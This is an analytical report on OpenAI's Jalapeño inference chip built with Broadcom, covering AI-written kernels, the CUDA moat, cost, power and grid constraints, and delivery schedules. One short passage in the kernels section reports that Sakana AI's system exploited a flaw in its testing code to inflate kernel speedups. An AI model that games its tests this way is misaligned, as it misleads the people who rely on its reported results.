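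Other researchers doubted the comparison. In 2023 a group led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and found that older algorithms and a commercial tool often did better. Google's researchers replied that the group had not first trained the system on other chips and had used far less computing power. *Nature* investigated and let the paper stand, adding an addendum in 2024. The argument lasted partly because outsiders could not repeat the tests on Google's confidential TPU designs. OpenAI has released much less about Jalapeño's circuits than Google did about AlphaChip.

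More recent work makes OpenAI's claims about its circuits easier to believe. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite and test programs, had removed unnecessary bits from a circuit for multiplying matrices. Google planned to use the improved circuit in a TPU. OpenAI reports the same kind of improvement in the same kind of circuit.

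By 2026, researchers were trying to design whole processors with AI. devtake, a technology blog, describes Design Conductor, an agent that used freely available tools to design a processor from a 219-word prompt. The processor used RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor can execute. But the agent designed it for ASAP7, a research model of a manufacturing process that no factory offers. devtake likens the gap between such a design and a TSMC tape-out to the gap between compiling a program and supporting it for 100 million users. Jalapeño has reached tape-out at TSMC, although with many engineers involved.

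In November 2026, OpenAI published *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, which covers the circuits in Jalapeño, work on AMD's hardware, and RISC-V processors that OpenAI's models improved or designed from a specification. The AMD and RISC-V work could provide better evidence than Jalapeño of what the models can do without Broadcom's help, because AMD's engineers can judge the results on their own hardware and RISC-V designs are often public.

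### AI-written kernels

AI has had a more visible effect on the software. A new accelerator can't be used until someone writes kernels for it, and good kernels take specialists a long time to write. Some of Jalapeño's kernels are about 3,000 lines long, and Shan and colleagues compare writing kernels for it to programming in assembly, the language closest to the hardware. OpenAI writes them in its own language, Gluon, which lets the programmer control where each piece of data goes.

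Codex writes a kernel, tests whether the kernel's output is correct, looks at a trace of where the time went and tries again. It does not always need a chip for this, because OpenAI built a simulator, chilisim, whose timings are within 5% of the real hardware's. Engineers guided Codex closely on the early kernels, then handed more of the work to a larger internal version of it. According to Shan and colleagues, Codex wrote the attention kernels for DeepSeek R1 without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers. OpenAI used this method to get three unplanned models running well within two months.

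On selected parts of GPT-OSS, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the code OpenAI's experts had written. OpenAI says these figures do not apply to the full model. If the selected parts took up half of the running time, for example, the whole model would run 20% to 29% faster. The experts had had working chips for only about three months and might have improved their code with more time. Saving that time is still an advantage for OpenAI.

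Such results need careful checking. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its system had written some GPU kernels 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones, then admitted that the system had exploited a flaw in the testing code. A similar error is unlikely to explain OpenAI's results, because OpenAI has its own tool for catching faulty kernels and the complete models gave accurate answers when Shan and colleagues checked them.

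### Whether this weakens Nvidia's CUDA advantage

CUDA is the platform programmers have used to write software for Nvidia's chips since 2007. It includes a large collection of ready-made code, and many engineers know it well. A company that switches to another chip has to replace that code and retrain its staff, which gives Nvidia an advantage that people in the industry call the CUDA moat.

Shan and colleagues call Nvidia's software moat "potentially dead". OpenAI started with no software for Jalapeño and had competitive results after three months with the chip. If AI can write good kernels for any well-documented accelerator, switching becomes much easier, and buyers can choose chips by price and performance. They add that Nvidia, despite a slight head start, had not let them benchmark Rubin in the same way, and they take this as a sign that Rubin's software is immature. That inference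 is weak, because Nvidia could have had other reasons to refuse.

TechInsights does not see Jalapeño as a direct competitor to Nvidia's chips, because it only does inference and OpenAI makes it only for its own use. It also calls software maturity a weak point. Shan and colleagues describe the software as already proven, but they had not seen it handle the long agent sessions they consider the better test. In Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), Ho listed Nvidia and AMD among the suppliers OpenAI will still need.

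OpenAI is also an unusual customer. It had some of the best kernel engineers and coding models in the world. It already maintained Triton, an alternative to writing CUDA directly, and built Gluon on top of it. It needed kernels for a fairly narrow set of language models, whereas CUDA also supports training, scientific simulation and thousands of smaller programs whose owners may never find it worthwhile to move. Nvidia can also use AI to improve its own kernels, but this helps a company with good software less than one starting from nothing.

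CUDA therefore protects Nvidia least with the largest AI companies, which run a few models on enormous numbers of chips and can afford to tune the software for each model. These companies are also among Nvidia's most important customers, so it could lose a lot of inference business even if most programmers stay with CUDA. OpenAI's plan only requires Codex to keep producing good kernels for OpenAI's models on OpenAI's chips, which it has done so far.

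## What 10 gigawatts means in chips, money and electricity

OpenAI's published results come from setups of at most 32 Jalapeño chips. The full plan would take millions of chips, though the exact number depends on what the 10 gigawatts includes.

### From gigawatts to chips

A Jalapeño rack pair holds 128 chips and draws about 160 kilowatts, so if the whole plan used Jalapeño:

- 10,000,000 kW ÷ 160 kW = 62,500 rack pairs
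- 62,500 × 128 = 8 million chips

OpenAI and its partners would have to install an average of 57 rack pairs a day for three years to reach 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts. That is 1% of the plan and would take 625 rack pairs, with 80,000 chips in total.

The companies have not said what the 10 gigawatts covers. In its October 2025 release, OpenAI promises "10 gigawatts of custom AI accelerators", which could mean the chips alone. SiliconANGLE (2025) took the figure as the power consumption of the installed systems. The Decoder's *Broadcom reportedly won't build OpenAI's custom chip unless Microsoft buys 40 percent* calls it data center capacity, which could also include cooling. The research group Epoch AI distinguishes IT power, which runs the computing hardware, from the power for the whole facility. Its *Largest AI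 data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by default sets a facility's peak power at 1.2 times its IT power for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 times for other operators.

| What the 10 gigawatts counts | Power per chip (kW) | Jalapeño chips (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone, at their rated power | 0.70 | 14.3 |
| Rack pairs, at the power they draw | 1.25 | 8.0 |
| Rack pairs, with the hosts' full supply reserved | 1.41 | 7.1 |
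| Whole site, 1.2 times the rack power | 1.50 | 6.7 |
| Whole site, 1.4 times the rack power | 1.75 | 5.7 |

The broadest definition of 10 gigawatts gives 60% fewer chips than the narrowest. Rack power is the most practical basis because Broadcom has to deliver racks, and their power is close to what Epoch AI means by IT power.

The number of chips also falls if later generations use bigger packages. If Jalapeño accounts for the first 1.3 gigawatts and its successors draw twice as much power per chip, the plan would need about 1 million Jalapeño chips and 3.5 million later ones. Each later chip should do much more work, so the lower count would not make the plan meaningfully smaller.

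### Dollars per gigawatt

When the companies announced the plan, Bass and Ghaffary estimated that chips for a gigawatt of AI computing cost about $35 billion, or $350 billion for 10 gigawatts. Two months earlier, Nvidia's Jensen Huang had estimated that a complete one-gigawatt data center cost $50 billion to $60 billion, most of it for Nvidia's hardware, SiliconANGLE reported.

Later figures for OpenAI's own chip are much lower. Gardizy reports in *OpenAI’s AI Chip Deal With Broadcom Hits $18 Billion Financing Snag* that the first phase would cost about $18 billion. Press reports put that phase at about 1.3 gigawatts, which works out to about $14 billion per gigawatt. The Decoder, summarizing Gardizy's report, puts the cost of producing the chips for all 10 gigawatts at up to $180 billion, or $18 billion per gigawatt.

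These last two figures are not quite consistent. At the first phase's cost per gigawatt, 10 gigawatts would cost $138 billion. The $180 billion figure may allow for more expensive later chips, or someone may have multiplied the first phase's $18 billion by ten as if that phase covered one gigawatt.

| Estimate | What it covers | Per gigawatt | For 10 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, August 2025 | Complete data center with Nvidia hardware | $50–60 billion | $500–600 billion |
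| Press, October 2025 | AI chips at the prices of the time | $35 billion | $350 billion |
| Whole OpenAI project | Chip production | up to $18 billion | up to $180 billion |
| First phase, if 1.3 gigawatts | Broadcom's chips | $14 billion | $138 billion |

The $35 billion and $14 billion estimates differ partly because they include different things. With 72 GB300s in a 140-kilowatt rack, a gigawatt is enough for about 514,000 GPUs, so $35 billion is $68,000 per GPU. Huang said in 2024 that a Blackwell GPU would cost $30,000 to $40,000, so the October estimate probably covers much of the rack too, although Bass and Ghaffary describe it as the cost of the chips alone. The $18 billion may cover less of the rack, and it presumably leaves out what OpenAI spent on its own designers.

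The rest is probably a real saving. At $18 billion for 1.3 gigawatts, each Jalapeño costs about $17,000. A GB300 has two compute dies, so the October estimate comes to $34,000 per die, twice as much. Without the contract, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from Broadcom's lower profit margins and how much from missing equipment.

Buildings and their electrical equipment cost extra. The best recent guide to that cost is Project Camellia, a 3.2-gigawatt campus that OpenAI plans in Effingham County, Georgia. County leaders value it at $20 billion, while Sachin Katti, who runs OpenAI's compute strategy, expects more than $30 billion, according to w.media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026). Neither figure can include much computing hardware, because at $14 billion per gigawatt, the chips alone for a site this size would cost at least $30 billion.

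Dividing by 3.2 gives $6 billion to $9 billion per gigawatt of grid power. Some of that power goes to cooling, so the cost per gigawatt of racks is higher, about $7.5 billion to $13 billion. For 10 gigawatts of racks, the sites would cost $75 billion to $130 billion. Adding the chips brings the total to very roughly $210 billion to $310 billion, about half of what Huang's figures imply. The total would be higher if the chip estimates leave out the hosts, switches and cables.

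Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) provides a rough check on the total. It puts a site in China running Huawei chips at $6.4 billion for 170 megawatts, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. That is more than the total for OpenAI's plan but well below Huang's range. Huawei's chips and Chinese construction costs differ enough that the comparison can only show that the total is in a plausible range.

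### A year's electricity

Running at full load all year (8,760 hours), 10 gigawatts of chips would use 87.6 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 87.6 billion kilowatt-hours, of electricity. The International Energy Agency estimates that all the world's data centers used about 485 TWh in 2025, so the plan would add about 18% to that total.

Actual use would differ somewhat from 87.6 TWh a year. At 550 watts per chip, the most OpenAI measured in its tests, the racks would use about 77 TWh a year. Cooling would add to this, though by less over a year than Epoch AI's factors suggest, because those are for the hottest conditions. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, 87.6 TWh would cost $7 billion. Five years of electricity for one gigawatt would therefore cost $3.5 billion, a quarter of the lowest estimate of what that gigawatt's chips would cost.

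No existing site comes near 10 gigawatts. The largest operating AI data center that Epoch AI tracks is Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power in November 2026. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's largest site, in Abilene, Texas, has 824. OpenAI's plan would fill almost ten sites the size of New Carlisle. It is also larger than the five biggest projects under construction combined, which should total 9.1 gigawatts when the last is complete in 2028. The site figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and Epoch AI expects one in five to be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

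### Where the racks would go

The October 2025 release named no sites. In OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, Broadcom's Hock Tan spoke of gigawatt-scale data centers "with Microsoft and other partners beginning in 2026". Other likely hosts are neoclouds, companies such as CoreWeave that specialize in renting out AI computing. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI is working with some of them and is trying to install racks sooner after they arrive at the loading dock.

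The Decoder reports that Broadcom wants Microsoft to commit to about 40% of the first phase's chips as a condition of financing them, and that Microsoft had not agreed. That share of the 1.3 gigawatts is 520 megawatts, or about 416,000 chips. Microsoft has room for that many, since its Wisconsin campus is the largest that Epoch AI expects anyone to complete, at 2,263 megawatts in 2028. But neither company has said that Jalapeño will go there.

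OpenAI also needs space for chips from its other deals. In autumn 2025 it agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips and planned at least 10 of Nvidia's. With Broadcom's 10, that makes at least 26 gigawatts, so OpenAI cannot assign every new site to its own chip. Its campuses in Abilene and New Mexico should together provide about 2.6 gigawatts of IT power by 2028. OpenAI has also chosen SB Energy, a developer backed by SoftBank, to build and run a 1.2-gigawatt site in Milam County, Texas. Camellia would add 3.2 gigawatts, some of it for cooling. Even if OpenAI used all four sites only for its own chips, they would hold at most about 7 of the 10 gigawatts, and it would need more sites for the rest.

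### Project Camellia and the grid

Camellia is the clearest example of a site that OpenAI designs itself. Friar presents it as a way to plan a building around the work its computers will do. That approach would suit racks that come in side-by-side pairs, but OpenAI has not said which chips it will install there.

The electricity will arrive too late for most of the plan. Georgia Power will deliver the 3.2 gigawatts in phases between 2028 and 2032, according to OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026). If it delivers the same amount each year, the site will have about 1.3 gigawatts by the end of 2029. After cooling and other overhead, that would power 0.9 to 1.1 gigawatts of racks, or about a tenth of the Broadcom plan. OpenAI said in July that significant work remained on the site's design, phasing and financing.

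The power contract passed its main review in August. In a joint letter with Georgia Power, the staff of the Georgia Public Service Commission (2026) did not object to it. They obtained Georgia Power's promise not to seek to recover lost revenue from households and small businesses if a data center customer ends its contract early. OpenAI's minimum payments would show how firmly it has committed to the site, but the contract is not public, according to The Current's *PSC boosts safeguards in Georgia Power's massive contract with OpenAI* (2026).

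Georgia Power still has to build the substations and transmission lines needed to deliver the contracted power, and in August it was waiting for state permits to expand two gas-fired plants, according to Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Data Center Moves Forward*. The utility's spokesman told the paper that it had the capacity to serve the campus. But an executive of its parent, Southern Company, told analysts that the contract pushed the company about 1 gigawatt beyond its recently approved capacity, Utility Dive reported.

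Many other customers want the same electricity. In March 2026, Georgia Power (2026) had commitments from 31 large customers for 12.4 gigawatts, with 7.8 gigawatts due by the winter of 2028–29. It added 3.2 gigawatts in April, which matches OpenAI's contract.

In return, OpenAI has agreed to let Georgia Power cut the supply to the campus by up to 1 gigawatt when the grid is under stress, the first such agreement the utility has made with a customer. Inference suits this arrangement because a company that serves models from many sites can send requests elsewhere for a few hours. The maximum cut is about the size of the shortfall Southern described, and the utility expects the arrangement to reduce the number of new power plants it needs.

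Construction could also start late. On November 17, 2026, county commissioners approved a preliminary site plan with six buildings, the second of three reviews. Van Brimmer (2026), in *Site plan for giant OpenAI data center approved on Georgia coast*, reports that workers are preparing the land and that construction should begin in early 2027. But opponents have filed three lawsuits, one alleging conspiracy and racketeering. Residents have also questioned a federal permit to fill 72 acres of wetlands, according to Effingham Herald's *Effingham County to Vote on OpenAI Data Center Plan on Election Day* (2026). The commissioners postponed a vote on a moratorium until January. The moratorium would apply only to future data centers, so local politics is more likely to delay OpenAI's next site in the area than this one.

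### Ways around the grid

Developers who can't wait for a grid connection increasingly generate their own power. Shan and colleagues say that grid delays repeatedly last longer than it takes to build and equip a data center. Operators respond by installing gas turbines and generators on site, as at Colossus 2, whose grid connection lags far behind its needs. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that North America accounted for 80% of the power in the giant data center proposals of 2025, and that developers plan to operate the largest of these campuses entirely without grid power.

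pv magazine's *SB Energy secures $1 billion from OpenAI and SoftBank* (2026) reports that OpenAI and SB Energy plan to build new solar farms with storage at the Milam County site. Solar panels in Texas produce about a quarter of their rated output on average over a year. Running 1.2 gigawatts around the clock on solar alone would take nearly 5 gigawatts of panels and a lot of storage, so the site will probably need other sources too.

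The known sites have enough power for a first phase of 1.3 gigawatts, if OpenAI and its partners give Jalapeño priority over other chips. The public record does not show enough grid connections for all 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029, though OpenAI may have private agreements, and its partners have sites of their own. OpenAI could also replace old GPUs with its own chips in existing buildings, which would require no new grid connections but would add less to its total computing capacity.

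### What efficiency is worth when power is short

Because power is so hard to get, OpenAI has good reason to value performance per watt over a low chip price. Jalapeño is estimated to do roughly 30% more work per watt than the GB300 on DeepSeek R1. A company with a gigawatt of older chips, plenty of power and fixed demand could use a 30% gain to do the same work with 23% less electricity, saving about $160 million a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the company instead had no spare power but could sell every token it produced, it would get 30% more output from the same site. Expanding to get that output would require another 300 megawatts of older chips, which would cost $6 billion to $9 billion at the lower prices above, and a grid connection that might take years.

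This also explains why a cheap but inefficient chip can be a bad purchase. Shan and colleagues report that Huang warned at Computex against choosing the wrong architecture just because its chips cost less. He was defending Nvidia's high prices, but his reasoning applies equally to Jalapeño.

### Whether efficiency lowers total use

More efficient chips may not reduce OpenAI's electricity use. Friar cites the Jevons paradox. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper steam power made engines worthwhile for more tasks. Friar likewise expects that as AI gets cheaper, companies will use it for more tasks, such as reviewing every contract or tailoring an analysis to every customer.

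The effect of more efficient chips on electricity use depends on how strongly demand responds. If chips become ten times as efficient and people use ten times as many tokens, electricity use stays the same. Sam Altman described demand growing twentyfold for a tenfold gain in efficiency, which would double electricity use. If demand always responded that strongly, a 30% gain in efficiency would raise demand by 41% and electricity use by 8%.

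Altman's ratio is weak evidence for such a forecast, because AI models also became much more useful as they got cheaper, and some of the extra demand would have come even without lower prices. Electricity is a small part of the cost of a token, so a chip that only saves power would lower prices by much less than 30%. Friar, as OpenAI's finance chief, also has an interest in showing that demand will keep up with spending.

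In the short term, grid capacity affects electricity use more than the paradox does. A company that is short of power will use all it can get however efficient its chips are, so a more efficient chip raises its output but leaves its electricity use about the same. Over several years, higher revenue from each site would give OpenAI more reason and more money to build others. Greg Brockman told Bass and Ghaffary that 10 gigawatts is "a drop in the bucket" compared with what OpenAI needs, so a more efficient chip is unlikely to make OpenAI build less.

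## Delivery dates, volumes and manufacturing supply

OpenAI wants far more than 10 gigawatts, so the pace of the plan depends on how fast its partners can make and install the chips. The official start date has hardly moved since October 2025, but OpenAI is unlikely to receive chips in large numbers until late 2027.

### The schedule from October 2025 to December 2026

| Date | Who | Expected schedule |
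|---|---|---|
| October 13, 2025 | OpenAI and Broadcom | First racks in the second half of 2026, last by the end of 2029 |
| December 11, 2025 | Hock Tan | Not much from OpenAI in 2026; 10 gigawatts between 2027 and 2029 |
| June 3, 2026 | Hock Tan | Production in late 2026; 1.3 gigawatts in 2027 |
| June 24, 2026 | OpenAI and Broadcom | Deployment starts by the end of 2026 |
| August 25, 2026 | OpenAI | Deployment starts by the end of 2026 |
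| August 25, 2026 | Shan and colleagues | Gradual increase through 2027, with most output at the end of the year |
| September 2, 2026 | Hock Tan | 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, more than 5 in 2028 |

Tan's 2026 forecasts come from earnings calls, which VectorShift transcribed in June and Statementdog transcribed in September (*博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*). ANI's *OpenAI, Broadcom Launch Jalapeno AI Chip for LLM Inference* (2026) reports the date given in the June 24 announcement.

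The end of 2026 is still within the companies' original window, the second half of the year, but leaves no room for further delay. A few racks would be enough to meet that date. In August, OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production, which involves checking that manufactured chips work reliably over long periods and in different conditions.

Neither company appears to have announced by early December that production racks were running. *Broadcom Is Building OpenAI's Secret Answer to Nvidia* (Sirois, 2026), an investor's column from December 2, still relied on Tan's September remarks for news of the chip. OpenAI may have installed some racks without announcing it, and it had until December 31 to meet its target.

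Tan said in September that Broadcom had shipped Jalapeño in the quarter that ended on August 2 and would keep shipping it in the next quarter. These were probably early units for testing. On the same call, he spoke of "production shipments" of Google's newest TPU and Meta's accelerator, but only of "shipments" of Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues wrote in late August that OpenAI would have only engineering samples for some time.

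Most of the output comes late partly because the revised chip, B0, was still in the factory in August. The first samples of A0 arrived about six months after tape-out, so at the same pace OpenAI would have B0 by about February 2027 at the latest. It then has to test the chips before it can safely order large numbers of them. An advanced wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once, typically takes three to four months to process, and packaging and testing add more time. Large deliveries would therefore start in the second half of 2027. B0 could arrive sooner if the engineers changed only its upper layers of wiring, because a factory can keep partly processed wafers in stock and finish them to the new design.

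### What Broadcom has told investors

Tan's statements about OpenAI became firmer during 2026. In December 2025 he called the 10 gigawatts "an agreement to be aligned". In June he said there was a "contractual commitment" to deploy 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, as part of the larger agreement. In September he called the same 1.3 gigawatts a "planned deployment" and said Broadcom had "line of sight" to more than 5 gigawatts in 2028. He has not described the other 8.7 gigawatts as a commitment.

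American securities law treats these phrases differently. Executives of a listed company may not make statements that are materially false or that mislead by leaving out important facts. A 1995 law protects them from many lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, provided they label them as forecasts and warn of the main risks. It does not cover false statements about the present, such as claiming to have a contract that does not exist. Broadcom would therefore face greater legal risk if the "contractual commitment" did not exist than if the 5 gigawatts never arrived.

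Disclosure rules still let executives leave a lot out. Companies have to report a major contract within four business days if it falls outside their ordinary business, but selling chips is Broadcom's ordinary business. Companies also have to disclose in their annual accounts when one customer provides at least 10% of revenue, though accounting rules don't require them to name the customer. Tan didn't have to say whether OpenAI must pay if its data centers are late, or whether the commitment depends on financing, which was still unsettled in October 2026.

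Tan did not have to name the buyer of a $10 billion order on Broadcom's September 2025 earnings call (AllMind AI, *AVGO Q3 2025 Earnings Call*), and the press wrongly attributed the order to OpenAI. Charlie Kawwas, who runs Broadcom's semiconductor business, ruled out OpenAI in October, and Tan named Anthropic as the buyer in December.

Broadcom has not identified the fifth customer, which placed a $1 billion order. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Broadcom expected to deliver the order toward the end of 2026, which would fit OpenAI's schedule. Tan confirmed only that the buyer was a real customer with a multi-year program, according to Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. But Broadcom has two unnamed customers besides OpenAI. In June it had $6 billion in orders from them and expected to start shipping to them in late 2026, so the fifth customer could easily be one of these.

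Broadcom's role seems to have narrowed since the October 2025 term sheet, which covered racks. When an analyst asked in June about selling racks rather than chips, Tan replied, "No rack. It's all chips." Celestica builds the racks, so a shipment from Broadcom is only an early step toward deployment.

### OpenAI's share of Broadcom's forecast

Broadcom has six customers for custom accelerators. The table shows the gigawatts it has disclosed for each.

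| Customer | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| OpenAI | not disclosed | 1.3 | more than 5 |
| Meta | not disclosed | 3 in total by the end of 2028 | |
| Google and two others | not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed |
| All six (estimate) | | about 10 | about 20 |

The estimate for all six comes from Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, who presented it to Tan on the September call. Tan agreed that demand came to 30 gigawatts over the two years. The optimistic view of the company in Morningstar's *Broadcom* is based on 20 gigawatts for Anthropic and OpenAI over two years, but that figure is Broadcom's own, so it does not independently confirm the forecast.

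Broadcom expects AI revenue of about $115 billion in its 2027 financial year and $230 billion in 2028. Rasgon pointed out that, for 30 gigawatts, this would be only $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt, and asked whether that was the right figure to use. (Statementdog's transcript has Tan saying that Broadcom "won't" ship about $350 billion of AI chips in those two years, but CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* has "will", the only version that makes sense.)

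Tan first said that customers might not have enough data centers ready to use all 30 gigawatts in that time, so the revenue forecast assumed somewhat less. He then said that the low figure proved his point that custom chips cost less than half as much as GPUs. Both explanations can be partly true, but whatever part of the low figure is due to a lack of data centers can't also be due to cheaper chips.

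The $345 billion would pay for 25 gigawatts at the roughly $14 billion per gigawatt reported for OpenAI's first phase, or 17 to 23 gigawatts at the $15 billion to $20 billion that another analyst said Tan had used in the past. If the first explanation accounts for the whole difference, OpenAI's 6.3 gigawatts would shrink in the same proportion, to between 3.6 and 5.2 by the end of 2028. If Google's and Anthropic's chips instead cost less per gigawatt than OpenAI's, OpenAI's figure doesn't need to be reduced.

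The dates are also ambiguous. Broadcom's financial year ends around the end of October, and Tan told Rasgon he was talking about financial years. An October 2027 deadline for the 1.3 gigawatts is hard to reconcile with most of the output coming at the end of that year. The two accounts are consistent if he meant the calendar year for OpenAI. He had also said in June that Broadcom's total shipments in 2027 would come mostly in the second half.

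At $14 billion per gigawatt, OpenAI's chips would account for about 16% of Broadcom's AI revenue in 2027 and 30% in 2028. They would also account for about 11% of Broadcom's total revenue in 2027 if its other businesses stay at their current size. That share would trigger the disclosure rule for large customers, unless the legal buyer is a financing company or a manufacturer such as Celestica.

### Wafers

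Tan has become more confident about supply. In December 2025 he saw no clear shortage of capacity for TSMC's 2- and 3-nanometer processes. In June 2026 he said Broadcom had secured the supply it needed for 2026 and 2027 and was working on the next two years. By September it had secured enough for its 2028 revenue forecast. He gave no such assurance for 2029, the last year of OpenAI's plan.

TSMC makes Jalapeño's compute die on 300-millimeter wafers, each of which fits roughly 60 dies of about 840 square millimeters. The 1.3 gigawatts planned for 2027 comes to about 1 million chips, so OpenAI would need 17,000 wafers if every die worked, or 29,000 if 60% did. OpenAI can use some imperfect dies, which would reduce the number of wafers needed. Five gigawatts of the same chip would take about 110,000 wafers at a 60% yield.

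Analysts generally put TSMC's 3-nanometer output at more than 100,000 wafers a month. At that rate, OpenAI's 2027 chips would use less than two weeks of production, and its 2028 chips about a month. But other companies reserve this capacity long in advance, including Nvidia for its Rubin chips, and a new factory takes years to build, so Broadcom has to have reserved OpenAI's share early.

### Advanced packaging

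TSMC then joins the compute die to its memory with a process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). It places the compute die, the input/output chiplet and the six HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a layer with very fine wiring that connects them. It then attaches the interposer to a substrate, a small board that carries power and signals between the chips and the rest of the computer. A mistake at this stage can ruin a good die and six expensive memory stacks.

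The interposer sits under all of these parts, so it is much larger than the compute die. If it covers roughly 2,000 square millimeters, as the sizes of the parts suggest, only 20 to 25 fit in the area of a wafer. A million packages would then need 42,000 to 52,000 wafers' worth of CoWoS capacity, more than the compute dies need at the yield assumed above. This is one reason packaging can limit the supply of AI chips even when there are spare dies.

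Substrates have been a bottleneck for Broadcom too. Tan said that its new plant in Singapore would start making them in the 2027 financial year and relieve a key part of the shortage. He did not say whether any customer had chosen to use the plant when an analyst asked, so it is unclear whether it will help with Jalapeño.

### Memory

A million Jalapeño chips need about 6 million stacks of HBM4, and 5 gigawatts of them would need 24 million. Nvidia's Rubin and AMD's newest accelerators use the same generation of memory, and only three companies make HBM in large quantities: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. HBM takes roughly three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so making more of it worsens the shortage of ordinary memory.

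CRN reports that Broadcom does not supply memory to its customers, but this can't be true of HBM, which Tan listed among the supplies behind Broadcom's forecast. Broadcom's chief financial officer, Amie Thuener, also partly attributed a fall in gross margin, from 77% to 75% of revenue in one quarter, to the growing memory content of its accelerators. CRN's statement makes more sense for ordinary server memory. The host processors beside each rack of Jalapeño chips need a lot of it, and OpenAI could have finished accelerators that it cannot use because the hosts lack memory.

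Tan considers data centers a bigger problem than parts. In June he said that customers were ordering early mainly because they had to line up power and buildings, and that some of the delivery dates they requested were only hopes. In September he said Broadcom could ship significantly more, but wondered whether customers would install the chips on time. Tan has an incentive to say the bottleneck is outside Broadcom, and he also admitted that demand exceeded the supply he had secured for 2027. Data centers and parts are probably both limits, for different customers at different times.

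### Competing with Google and Anthropic for Broadcom's capacity

If Broadcom runs short of wafers, packaging or memory, it has to decide which customers wait. OpenAI accounts for only about an eighth of the gigawatts Broadcom plans to ship in 2027, while Anthropic accounts for half. Google has a long-term agreement to spend what Tan called a very substantial amount. Anthropic uses Google's TPUs, which Broadcom has made for a decade and already ships in volume.

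OpenAI has the newest chip of the three and, unlike Google, needs outside money to pay for it. Thuener said investors had already funded Anthropic's first gigawatt in June. A shortage would therefore probably delay OpenAI first, especially if its data centers or financing were not ready when the chips were. But Broadcom wants to depend less on Google's chip designs, and OpenAI is its best chance to do so. Tan expects OpenAI to be Broadcom's second-largest accelerator customer in 2028.

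OpenAI's cloud partners also influence which chips it uses. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, asked how Tan could be sure of the orders when OpenAI and Anthropic rely on data centers owned by other companies, which may prefer different chips. Tan conceded this was true in the short term. He expects both companies to run their own data centers eventually, but many of the planned chips have to be deployed before OpenAI's largest new sites are finished.

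### The partnership with Samsung

On September 9, 2026, OpenAI said that it was also working on chips with Samsung. Harrison Kim, the head of OpenAI Korea, told reporters in Seoul about "joint production and research on the next-generation chips we are developing", according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says working with Samsung on next-generation chips, deepening cooperation* (2026). He gave no details, and Samsung said it could not confirm information about customers.

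Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung* takes this to mean that Samsung's foundry, which makes chips for other companies, may manufacture some of OpenAI's processors alongside TSMC. The article says this suggests OpenAI expects to need enormous volumes. But OpenAI did not specify whether Samsung would make Jalapeño or a different chip. Each foundry has its own design rules, so moving an existing chip to another foundry means redoing much of its layout. Samsung is therefore more likely to make a later chip than to add to Jalapeño's 2027 supply.

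Kim may also have meant memory. Samsung probably supplies Jalapeño's HBM4, and it makes the logic die under each HBM4 stack in its own foundry. OpenAI has a patent on placing memory farther from the processor, so it has ideas about changing this part of the package. Joint research on a custom memory stack would fit Kim's words without involving the processor.

The partnership does not appear to take work from Broadcom. Samsung would replace TSMC as the manufacturer, and OpenAI would still need a company to turn its design into a finished layout and supply the high-speed connections. A week before Kim's remarks, Tan said Broadcom was developing both the second and third generations with OpenAI. Samsung's chip-design business could do some of this work for a separate chip, but neither company has said it will.

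Samsung might not solve a shortage either. Hsiao (2026) reports in *OpenAI's deeper Samsung tie-up lands on a foundry* that Samsung's foundry is running out of capacity. Still, a second manufacturer would give OpenAI some protection if TSMC could not expand fast enough. In June, an analyst asked Tan whether Broadcom was considering other foundries for this reason. Tan said he was comfortable with his supply but did not say whether Broadcom was considering them.

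### The second and third generations

Neither company has given a delivery date for the second- or third-generation chip. The second generation was close to tape-out by September 2026. Tan said only that the 5 gigawatts in 2028 would combine Jalapeño and its successor.

Jalapeño's schedule gives a rough guide to the second chip's timing. Jalapeño taped out in November 2025, its first deployment is due about 13 months later, and most of its initial output should come about two years after tape-out. If the second chip taped out around the end of 2026 and followed the same schedule, the first racks would arrive in early 2028 and large volumes near the end of that year. Most of the 5 gigawatts would then have to be Jalapeño. OpenAI could move faster the second time because it will already have working racks and software.

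At this pace, the third-generation chip would contribute little to the plan. If it taped out a year after the second, it would reach large volumes only around the end of 2029.

### The pace needed to reach 10 gigawatts

The plan requires 3.3 gigawatts a year if deployment is spread evenly over 2027, 2028 and 2029. Broadcom's outlook for OpenAI starts below that pace, so later deployments would have to exceed it. The table shows how much would be left for 2029 in different cases, ignoring the first few racks in 2026.

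| Case | 2027 (GW) | 2028 (GW) | Needed in 2029 (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even pace | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Broadcom's outlook | 1.3 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Half the outlook for 2028 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| First 1.3 gigawatts a year late | 0 | 1.3 | 8.7 |

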